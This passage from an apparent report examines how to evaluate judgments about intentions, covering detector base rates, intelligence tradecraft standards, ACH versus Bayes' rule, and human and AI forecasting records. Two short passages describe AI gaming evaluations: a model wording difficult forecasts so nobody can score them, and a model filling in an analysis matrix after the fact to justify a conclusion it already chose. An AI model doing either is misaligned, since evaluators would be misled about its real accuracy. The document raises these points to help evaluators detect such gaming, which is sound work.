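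Even a better detector could still raise mostly false alarms if hostile cases were rare. Suppose it caught 94% of hostile cases and flagged 2% of innocent ones, as in the figures for Bird Labs. If one case in a thousand were hostile, only 4.5% of its alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 90% of hostile cases could flag no more than about 0.09% of innocent ones. An evaluator would need to see about 3,300 innocent cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, whereas Taylor's auditors had only three innocent models and accused them all.

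A second test of the same quality would raise the 1.8% to about 24% if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, because a harmless quirk that sets off one test can also set off the other.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the last row of the table, the detector flags about 5,000 of 100,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 hostile ones. That helps if the next step is easy, such as asking the owner of the locked car another question, but it helps much less if the next step is calling up the reserves.

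An evaluator could correct for all this if she knew how common hostile intent was, but she can't count hostile cases without knowing which ones are hostile. She could try to estimate the share from the number of alarms. If the detector flags 5.5% of real cases, the formula (5.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives an estimate of about 0.6% hostile. But the 5% false-alarm rate was measured on innocent cases in a test. If the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of innocent people in real life, the correct estimate is zero and every alarm is false.

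## Do the procedures of intelligence analysis make judgments better?

Intelligence agencies had to grade judgments about intentions long before language models existed, and they mostly graded the reasoning instead of the answer. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't attend another government's deliberations, so she relies on analysts to work out what it is planning. She often can't check their answer either, but as soon as they finish a report, a reviewer can check whether it describes its sources, considers other explanations and states what the analysts don't know.

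Grading the reasoning can also seem fairer. Sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, as Kent said of the Cuba estimate, and an agency that punished every wrong answer might teach its analysts to be vague. An evaluator could also grade an AI model's judgments by the reasoning behind them. Grading this way is only useful if good procedures lead to better judgments, and agencies adopted most of their procedures without testing whether they improve judgments.

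### The American standards

After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the American agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the law required ODNI to make someone responsible for checking that finished reports show proper "analytic tradecraft", the working methods of the profession. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, better known as ICD 203, sets the rules for writing and evaluating reports.

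According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, analysis must be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of tradecraft. A report should describe the quality of its sources, explain its uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, be relevant to its readers, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate, and use charts or maps where they help. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the placing of relevance only fifth. Accuracy comes eighth. The directive that sets the standards acknowledges that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and can be judged only in retrospect, but a grader can apply the other eight standards on the day a report comes out.

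ICD 203 also gives fixed meanings to words of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The table stops a writer from meaning 55% by "very likely", but the ranges are too wide for precise scoring. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the analyst's Brier score could be anything from 0.30 to 0.64.

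Graders don't always agree on how well a report meets the standards. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had fifteen people use a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to grade 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Even after training, individual graders' scores were unreliable. Averages over several graders were much more reliable, and the team recommended using at least three. Averaging helps with disagreement, but graders can agree that a report is well argued without knowing whether its conclusions are right.

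### ACH on the border

The best-known procedure for considering alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favourite hypothesis and neglect other evidence. In the case of State A's troops, an analyst would follow eight steps.

1. List the hypotheses: State A intends to attack, to coerce State B, or to hold an exercise.
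2. List the important evidence.
3. Rate each item against each hypothesis, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove any item that fits all the hypotheses about equally well.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the score closest to zero ranks first.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.
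7. Report how likely each hypothesis looks, including those that lost.
8. Name future events that would change the ranking, such as an ultimatum to State B.

The table shows some invented evidence. The percentages in brackets show how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. They are not part of ACH, but will be needed to compare it with Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | Attack | Coerce | Exercise |
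|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks gather near the border | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) |
| Field hospitals receive blood supplies | +2 (80%) | −1 (40%) | −1 (20%) |
| Troops move at night, unannounced | +1 (60%) | −1 (30%) | −1 (30%) |
| The army books trains home for next month | −1 (30%) | +1 (60%) | +2 (80%) |
| **ACH score** | **−1** | **−2** | **−2** |

The tanks fit every hypothesis, so the analyst drops that row. Attack then has the least evidence against it and ranks first. The ranking depends on the blood supplies, because without them all three hypotheses score −1. State A could also manipulate the ranking by booking trains home to make an attack look less likely.

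### Where Bayes' rule disagrees

Unlike ACH, Bayes' rule takes into account how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived. It multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 100%. If the items are independent, the probability of the remaining three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.144, under "attack", 0.072 under "coerce" and 0.048 under "exercise".

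Suppose that 70% of buildups like this one are exercises, 25% are attempts at coercion and 5% are preparations for an attack.

| | Attack | Coerce | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH score | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Bayes' rule, starting from 5%, 25% and 70% | 12% | 31% | 57% |

Bayes' rule also ranks attack first when the starting probabilities are equal, but ranks it last with the unequal ones. The evidence raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 12%, but attacks were so rare that an exercise is still the best explanation. The analyst could add a row to the ACH matrix for the fact that State A usually holds exercises here, but a −1 against attack in that row would only produce a three-way tie, however rare attacks were.

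The starting probabilities are themselves judgments, but an analyst who uses Bayes' rule has to state them, so a colleague can dispute them.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that ACH scoring ignores evidence that supports a hypothesis, so a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. They trace this rule to a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a single black swan can refute "all swans are white". A claim about what one government intends is not a universal law, and a single piece of contrary evidence rarely refutes it.

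The scores also depend on how readily someone writes −2 instead of −1. In another of their examples, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A a score of −5. But depending on what each thinks deserves a −2, B gets −6, −5 or −3. The first analyst therefore favours A, the second has a tie and the third favours B, even though they agree about the evidence. (The paper prints the first and third verdicts the wrong way round.)

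### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half learned ACH and had to use it, and the other half could work however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four invented tribes. They knew how large the tribes were and how common twelve features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. They also knew that a truth serum had made the detainee answer truthfully.

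The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct answers, assuming that the features were independent within each tribe. The smallest tribe, Acanda, made up 5% of the population, and the correct probability that the detainee belonged to it was 8%. An analyst who combined the twelve features perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have judged Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
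|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Agreement with the correct ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with the true usefulness of each feature (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts using ACH were slightly less accurate and less coherent, but neither difference was statistically significant. If ACH had no effect, gaps at least that large would occur about one time in seven. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ACH makes final judgments worse, and it provides no evidence that ACH makes them more accurate.

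Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which features were informative, probably because they had to compare each feature with every tribe. But the ACH users who were best at this did not make more accurate judgments, whereas in the other group the best did. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the cause is ACH's scoring rule, which reduces each item of evidence to 0, −1 or −2.

Both groups did badly. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 13 points, smaller than the average analyst's error in either group.

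*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same 50 analysts' written workings, so its results are not an independent test. The ACH group had not followed all the steps and was less likely than the other group to use the tribes' sizes. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. 80% of the analysts who were free to choose their own method had drawn up a matrix much like ACH's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether drawing a matrix helps, because it mostly compares ACH's way of using one with whatever analysts would have done anyway.

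### Evidence in words

Real intelligence reports rarely give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, six cases about people suspected of graffiti. The graduates had to decide whether each suspect was a gang member or an unaffiliated street artist. The evidence was a police background check, which called one of these possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants. Each informant had a standard NATO rating, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged".

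These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with each other. Before judging the cases, participants gave a percentage for each phrase and rating. On average, they took "likely" to mean 68% and "highly likely" to mean 77%, which is below the range ICD 203 gives for "very likely". The researchers could then use each participant's own percentages to calculate what that participant should conclude.

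Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve judgments on any of the study's measures. With or without it, people gave the two possibilities probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and their conclusions were far more cautious than their own readings of the evidence justified. The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence in each pair except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped. Answers that should have matched differed by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, and the gap between the two groups was just short of statistical significance. ACH users also tended to mark an informant's statement as supporting what he claimed even when they had rated him no better than a coin toss, which made his statement worthless as evidence.

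Their paper also describes an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. In the border example, an analyst might give separate rows to two newspaper reports that came from the same railway clerk.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer thought. In a more recent experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets compared hypotheses without any ACH training. Their choices suggested that 66% weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. The researchers then changed the credibility of the evidence so that a different answer became the best one. Almost everyone in the balanced group switched to the new answer, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, a figure that is very uncertain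 because the group had only nine people.

A companion experiment with 161 people at a British university tested the layout of the matrix. ACH puts the hypotheses in columns. People who saw them in rows, so that they could read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right, were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Correcting the arithmetic improved the 50 British analysts' judgments more than ACH did. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, so Mandel and colleagues replaced each set with the closest one that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each original probability by the set's total instead reduced it to 13.

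Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit.

Some of this improvement would occur even if the analysts knew nothing. When the researchers corrected and averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount, because the average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly safe guess. But averaging also brought the analysts' *ranking* of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it did not do for the random numbers. The group evidently had some knowledge that individual errors had obscured.

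An evaluator can use both corrections without knowing the answer. If a model gives 60% for attack, 50% for coercion and 40% for exercise when asked about each separately, dividing each figure by the 150% total gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The evaluator can also average several answers from one model, or one answer from each of several models. But averaging won't remove a mistake that all the answers share, and answers from the same model are likely to share many.

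### The case for keeping ACH

Defenders of ACH can reply that it is meant to rank hypotheses and was not designed for problems with exact numbers. But Mandel and colleagues compared rankings as well as probabilities and found no benefit, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. The graffiti experiment, which used words instead of exact numbers, supports their view.

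The reply is stronger for steps that the experiments left out. Participants received a complete list of hypotheses and all the evidence, but in real work the hardest part may be thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, analysts before the Iraq war gave too little thought to the possibility that Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons. Making analysts list every hypothesis before they start might help, but neither experiment could have detected that benefit. Neither experiment included a government trying to deceive the analyst either, because the truth serum ruled that out.

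Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. Heuer pointed out that when analysts disagree, a matrix can show exactly where. A colleague who knows that State A's field hospitals restock every spring can change one row and see that the evidence no longer points to an attack. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished reports usually leave out rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources, and that AI tools could record every step of the analysis in a searchable log.

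The audit trail is a good reason to keep the matrix, but not the scoring rule. Analysts could write probabilities in the cells, add a row for the starting probabilities and apply Bayes' rule. Their colleagues could still check every step.

### Twelve techniques for fifteen models

AI models can also follow these procedures, including the tedious work of filling in matrices. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases drawn from research papers, company accounts, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. An AI system removed the conclusions from each document, and the models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

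Each model did this twice, first answering directly and then with the option to choose from 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology. Another AI model then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings like those used in chess.

The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model when it answered directly, gained the most, with its share of comparisons won rising from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best, lost the most, falling from 72% to 57%. But strength doesn't explain the pattern, because other strong models barely changed. Averaged over all 15 models, the effect was almost zero.

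The paper's full results show that the effect differed by subject. In finance, computer failures and accidents, 11 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, and the average gain across all 15 was 25 points. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, 12 did worse, and the average loss was also 25 points. Models had to give a single hypothesis in the scientific cases but could give any number in the others. The techniques may therefore help mainly by making the list of hypotheses longer and more varied. That would be useful for judging intentions, where a missing hypothesis can ruin the analysis. But Zhong and colleagues also found runs in which a model generated several good hypotheses while using the techniques and then left most of them out of its answer.

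None of the cases concerned anyone's hidden intentions, and the AI judge assessed the quality of the hypotheses, not whether they were true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order, but they also assessed quality rather than truth.

HypoArena also included hypotheses taken from the original documents, without telling the judge where they came from. These original hypotheses came first out of 31 entries when the judge scored each set of answers separately on a scale of 1 to 5, but eighth when it compared answers in pairs. Even in the accident cases, where investigators had spent months examining the evidence, the judge ranked both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's entries above the hypotheses from the official reports in the paired comparisons. The official hypotheses are not always true, and Sonnet's may sometimes have been better. But a judge with only the case file could not check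 which hypotheses were true, so it had to go by how good they looked.

### Fluent analysis

In June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warned in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. She argued that language models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, in confident language and with structured arguments that resemble human reasoning. A busy analyst may accept them without checking.

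Pfaff recommends that reports show which parts an AI system contributed and which prompts produced them, and that analysts use several different models. Agencies should also keep logs and review cases where AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. These precautions are sensible, though an agency can only review the mistakes it discovers. Pfaff also wants agencies to reinforce structured techniques, to keep human thinking at the centre of analysis. ACH is one of these techniques, and the experiments on it give little reason to expect that it will make analysts' own judgments more accurate.

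The audit trail is also harder to trust when a model writes it. Like a human analyst, a model can settle on "attack" and then fill in a matrix to match, but it can do so in seconds and for any conclusion. An evaluator can test for this by changing the evidence. If she removes the blood supplies, which decided the ranking, and the model changes the other ratings so that attack still wins, the matrix did not produce the verdict. She can also ask another copy of the model to argue for "exercise" from the same file. If both matrices look equally careful, she can't use their quality to choose between them.

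### What a good argument is evidence of

A well-made argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion the more often wrong conclusions come with equally good arguments. Suppose 90% of correct judgments come with a well-made argument, and so do 70% of wrong ones. An evaluator who starts out thinking a judgment is 50% likely to be right should raise that to 56% if the argument is good (0.9 divided by 1.6) and lower it to 25% if the argument is bad (0.1 divided by 0.4). With these figures, grading the procedure is much more useful for finding judgments to distrust than for finding judgments to believe.

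If developers train a model to write reports that satisfy ICD 203, nearly all its judgments will come with good arguments, including the wrong ones. If the rates rise to 99% for right judgments and 98% for wrong ones, a good argument raises the evaluator's confidence in a judgment from 50% to only 50.3%. To measure these rates for a particular model, she needs judgments she can check against what happened.

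## Can forecasts test a judgment about intentions?

Nobody can observe an intention, but it makes some events more likely, and an evaluator can watch for those events. For example, State A will probably move field hospitals to the border if it intends to attack, but probably not if it is only holding an exercise. A judgment about State A's intentions therefore implies a forecast about the hospitals, which an evaluator can score within weeks instead of waiting decades for an archive to open.

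### From an intention to a forecast

To derive the forecast, the evaluator needs the probability of the event under each intention, which this section calls a link. Suppose State A moves its field hospitals 80% of the time when it intends to attack, 30% when it intends to coerce State B and 10% when it is holding an exercise. The AI model gave these intentions probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, so its judgment implies a chance of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 41%, that the hospitals will move. A rival judge's probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20% imply a 31% chance.

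The table shows the Brier score (the squared error, so lower is better) that each of them gets.

| What happens | Model (41%) | Rival (31%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals move | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| The hospitals stay where they are | 0.17 | 0.10 |

One such event provides very little evidence about who is the better judge. Suppose the evaluator assumes that one of the two forecasts is right and starts out 50% confident in each. If the hospitals move, she should be 57% confident in the model's forecast (0.41 divided by 0.72). If they stay, she should be 54% confident in the rival's.

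Even if the model's forecast of 41% is exactly right, the hospitals will stay where they are 59% of the time, and the rival will get the better score each time. On average the model leads by only 0.01 per crisis. It would take about 390 similar, independent crises for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Fewer would be needed if the forecasts were about something State A did only when it intended to attack. The two forecasts would then be 30% and 10%, and about 84 crises would be enough, though that is still far more than anyone is likely to have.

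The evaluator could also ask about more events in the same crisis, such as whether State A will cancel leave, stockpile blood or close its airspace. Together the outcomes might reveal what State A intended, but she would still have only one intention on which to grade the two judges.

### When the links are wrong

Suppose State A does intend to coerce. The rival gave this 70% and the model 50%, so the rival made the better judgment. Graded directly on the three intentions, the rival would score 0.14 and the model 0.38.

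But suppose the evaluator is wrong about how coercion works, and a state that wants its threat to be believed may move its hospitals 90% of the time, not 30%. The hospitals then probably move, and the rival gets the worse score, 0.48 against the model's 0.35. Over many such crises the rival would average 0.44 and the model 0.33, so more data would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. If she had used the correct 90%, the forecasts would have been 71% for the model and 73% for the rival, and she would have seen that whether the hospitals moved could hardly distinguish the two.

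In this example, the model's forecast exceeds the rival's by 0.2 × (attack link − coercion link). So when the hospitals move, the judge that gains depends only on whether attackers move hospitals more often than coercers do. An evaluator who isn't sure whether they do should pick a different event.

She could instead let each judge supply its own links, but then a mistake about the links can hide a mistake about intentions. A third judge might rule out an attack, give coercion a probability of 80%, and estimate that coercers move their hospitals 49% of the time. Its forecast would also be 41%. A good score would support the judge's views about intentions and links together, but neither separately. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with goals and planners.

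The evaluator might ask a good forecaster to estimate the links, since each is a conditional forecast, such as whether the hospitals will move if State A means to coerce. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people at conditional forecasting. His examples use conditions that anyone can check, such as who wins an election. A forecaster would get no feedback on the link about State A, because nobody can check whether it meant to coerce.

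The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study a related problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They could measure the links between intentions and moves the same way, by giving a player a secret plan to attack or to bluff and counting how often each plan leads to a certain move. But the results would describe Freeciv players, and governments may bluff differently.

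### Fifteen hundred forecasts from Canada

Analysts' forecasts can be very good when someone tracks their accuracy. The best-known record comes from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its director, Alan Barnes, gave the unit's probability words fixed numerical values. As David Mandel explains in Policy Options, "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The unit kept a record of the numbers but put only the words in its reports to officials.

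Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011, after experts had established what happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, which they split into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate of such events as the probability. The analysts' discrimination, meaning their ability to separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't, removed most of that score, and their calibration error was small. Excluding the few 50–50 forecasts, 94% of forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

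The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it by making the forecasts more extreme. A forecast of probability f became

f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

with a = 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. After rounding the results to the unit's own scale, they had reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction that worked best on these same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones. It also turns 90% into 100%, which earns the worst possible score whenever the event doesn't happen.

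The analysts did far better than the academic and other political experts whom Philip Tetlock had studied. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. But the two groups answered different questions, and Mandel warns against quick explanations of the gap.

It is unclear how much of this success involved intentions. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide within six months to launch an offensive war. That is close to a judgment about intentions, but observers can see only whether a war begins. If one of the governments had decided in the fifth month to attack the following year, the forecast might have looked right even though the decision had been made. The study also excluded judgments that explained events instead of predicting them, so an analyst's view of why a government had massed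 its troops would not have counted.

### Too vague to score

Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many forecasts. In about 20% of the forecasts with numbers, the analyst had described the event too loosely for the coders to say clearly whether it had happened. Roughly 16% of forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" or "might".

To test the effect of omitting these cases, the researchers put them back. Scoring the unclear outcomes as partly true raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. Treating "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the check on unclear outcomes was lenient, because no forecast can score worse than 0.25 when the outcome is coded as half true, whereas a confident forecast that is wrong can score close to 1.

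In a later collection of 3,622 forecasts, Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013, or 56%. An evaluator who ignores the rest may miss the hardest judgments, because analysts have good reason to be vague when they are unsure. The danger is greater with AI, because a model trained only on its scored forecasts can improve its record by wording every difficult forecast so that nobody can score it. The developer should report the share of unscorable forecasts next to the average score, or write the questions herself.

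### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Most intelligence reports have no numerical probabilities behind them, so someone has to work out what forecasts they imply. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared American intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. Five analysts who hadn't written the reports read them and estimated the implied probabilities. The market was more accurate than these estimates.

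Mandel disputed this conclusion the following year. The five readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate than the market's after they had read the reports. Their estimates of what the reports meant also correlated strongly with what they personally believed. The study can't distinguish poor reports from readers who were poor at working out what the reports implied.

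The dispute matters for AI judges because a model can write two pages about State A's aims without stating a probability. If a second model then extracts a forecast from those pages, the score will partly depend on how the second model interpreted them. Asking the judge for probabilities before the event is much safer.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems will give a number for any question, and in 2026 the best of them became about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. They improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier comparison on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, well behind the 0.081 scored by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human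 Superforecasters* later projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

AI probably matched superforecasters sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of violent events, and AI had already matched people on these in May. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off political events. On these, a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast.

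Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the study compares new AI systems with old human results. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

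The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
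|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. That doesn't prove the teams are equal, and the best individuals are still human: four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But nine had done so in the spring. In a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports. (He works with a company that makes one of them.)

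A forecaster can predict events well without judging intentions well. Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The answer to the second depended on what OpenAI's managers wanted, but a forecaster could do well on it just by knowing how long companies usually take to prepare such a filing. Likewise, a model could use the rarity of attacks to forecast correctly that the troops on the border won't attack, without knowing why they are there.

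An evaluator can check for this by asking the model for both a direct forecast about the hospitals and its probabilities for each intention. If forecasts derived from the intentions are consistently worse than the direct ones, either the direct forecasts use information missing from the model's account of State A's intentions, or the links between intentions and outcomes are wrong.

### Leaked answers and lopsided questions

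Waiting for events takes time, so developers often test models on questions whose answers are already known, which is called backtesting. But the model may have read the answer in training, as with the Cuban missile crisis. Telling it to forget the answer doesn't help much. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that models asked to pretend not to know an outcome don't behave as if they really didn't know it.

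Search tools can also leak answers, for example when an article with an old date has a newer headline. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Leaks could account for the system's entire 0.003 lead if they gave away the answers to just 3% of the questions.

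The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose that in 2026 an evaluator collects only questions that already have answers, and one of them is "Will State A attack before 2035?" The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be known until 2035.

Nearly all the questions in a set can also have the same answer. If five of 100 border crises end in an attack, a forecaster who always says 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. That looks better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074, even though the forecaster can't tell one crisis from another. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore aren't directly comparable. An evaluator should always report what a simple rule, such as always forecasting the usual frequency, would have scored on the same set.

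On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the results up to 11 August, found that 442 of the forecasters with enough data did worse than the price. After correcting for the number of forecasters compared, it found that none reliably beat the price. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on other people's judgment. A model judging a hidden intention usually has no price to copy, because a market can only pay out on something people can observe.

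### A war the models had not read about

Li and his co-authors studied the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Their five models had finished training before then, so the training data could not reveal what happened. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models news published before each one. They then asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check, such as whether Iran would retaliate or whether gas prices would rise.

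They scored the answers by subtracting the average error from 1, so higher is better and always answering 50% would earn 0.50.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and nuclear sites | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were better at tracing economic consequences than at interpreting ambiguous intentions, but the evidence for this is thin. Some of the economic questions were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The political questions concerned only two events, the appointment of Iran's new supreme leader and Iran's apology to its neighbours. The models averaged 0.76 on the appointment, which was better than their 0.73 on the tanker attacks. Their low score on signalling comes almost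 entirely from four questions about the apology, on which they averaged 0.61.

The scoring uses the unsquared error, which rewards a forecaster for exaggerating, and the researchers note that some models' very confident answers may have raised their scores. They also had to count anything that hadn't happened by their cutoff as a "no", although they gave each question at least a week. One question was whether Iran could begin to pursue ceasefire talks. There were already rumours that Iranian intelligence had secretly approached the CIA, so Iran may have been pursuing talks without the coders being able to tell.

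On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models disagreed about how to interpret a huge American military buildup while talks with Iran continued in Geneva. GPT-5.4 wrote that President Trump wanted "leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake". Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the buildup had created its own momentum and that the United States could no longer rely mainly on diplomacy or sanctions. Claude scored 0.81 on that day's three questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63.

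The strikes showed that Claude had made the better forecast, but not that GPT-5.4 had misjudged what the president wanted. Both models' accounts of his motives could be true, since a threat made for leverage can become hard to withdraw.

### Trying a move on a real person

A model that learns to forecast only by observing may also mistake correlation for cause. For example, a negotiator may make concessions mainly when she already expects the other side to agree. A model trained on records of such negotiations will learn that agreement tends to follow concessions, even if the concessions made no difference. It may then wrongly advise someone to make concessions when the other side isn't ready to agree.

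Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, express the difference in causal inference notation. Let h be the conversation so far, a the next move and Y the other person's response. Records of past negotiations show P(Y | h, a), the probability of a response after people *chose* that move. Someone deciding on a move needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of the response if she makes the move regardless of why others made it. The most direct way to estimate this second probability is to choose moves at random and see how people respond.

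They looked for studies that had tested a model's forecasts in a similar way. To qualify, a study had to meet three conditions in the same experiment:

- the system or the experimenter selected the action
- a real person responded to it
- the researchers compared that response with a forecast that took the action into account

Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on modelling other agents, published between 1999 and 2026. In nine, the main evaluation measured a person's response to an assigned action, and only two of those evaluations also scored a suitable forecast. One predicted how a learner would do in an educational game that chose its next teaching step at random. The other showed people a robot succeeding or failing at a task and predicted how far they would trust it with different tasks. Neither used a language model. Jiang and Wang then checked every experiment in the 25 works on language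 models and found none that qualified.

Most of the other works tested something else. Forty measured whether the system achieved its objective, 32 tested predictions of what happened next in recorded data, and 25 tested inferences about what another agent currently thought or felt. A negotiating assistant can get a good deal while completely misreading the other side, so success at the task is weak evidence that its predictions were right.

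Jiang and Wang's count doesn't show how common such experiments are. They found both qualifying studies only by searching specifically for them, and they acknowledge that they may have missed others. The count also doesn't show that language models would do badly on the test, since nobody in their sample had run it.

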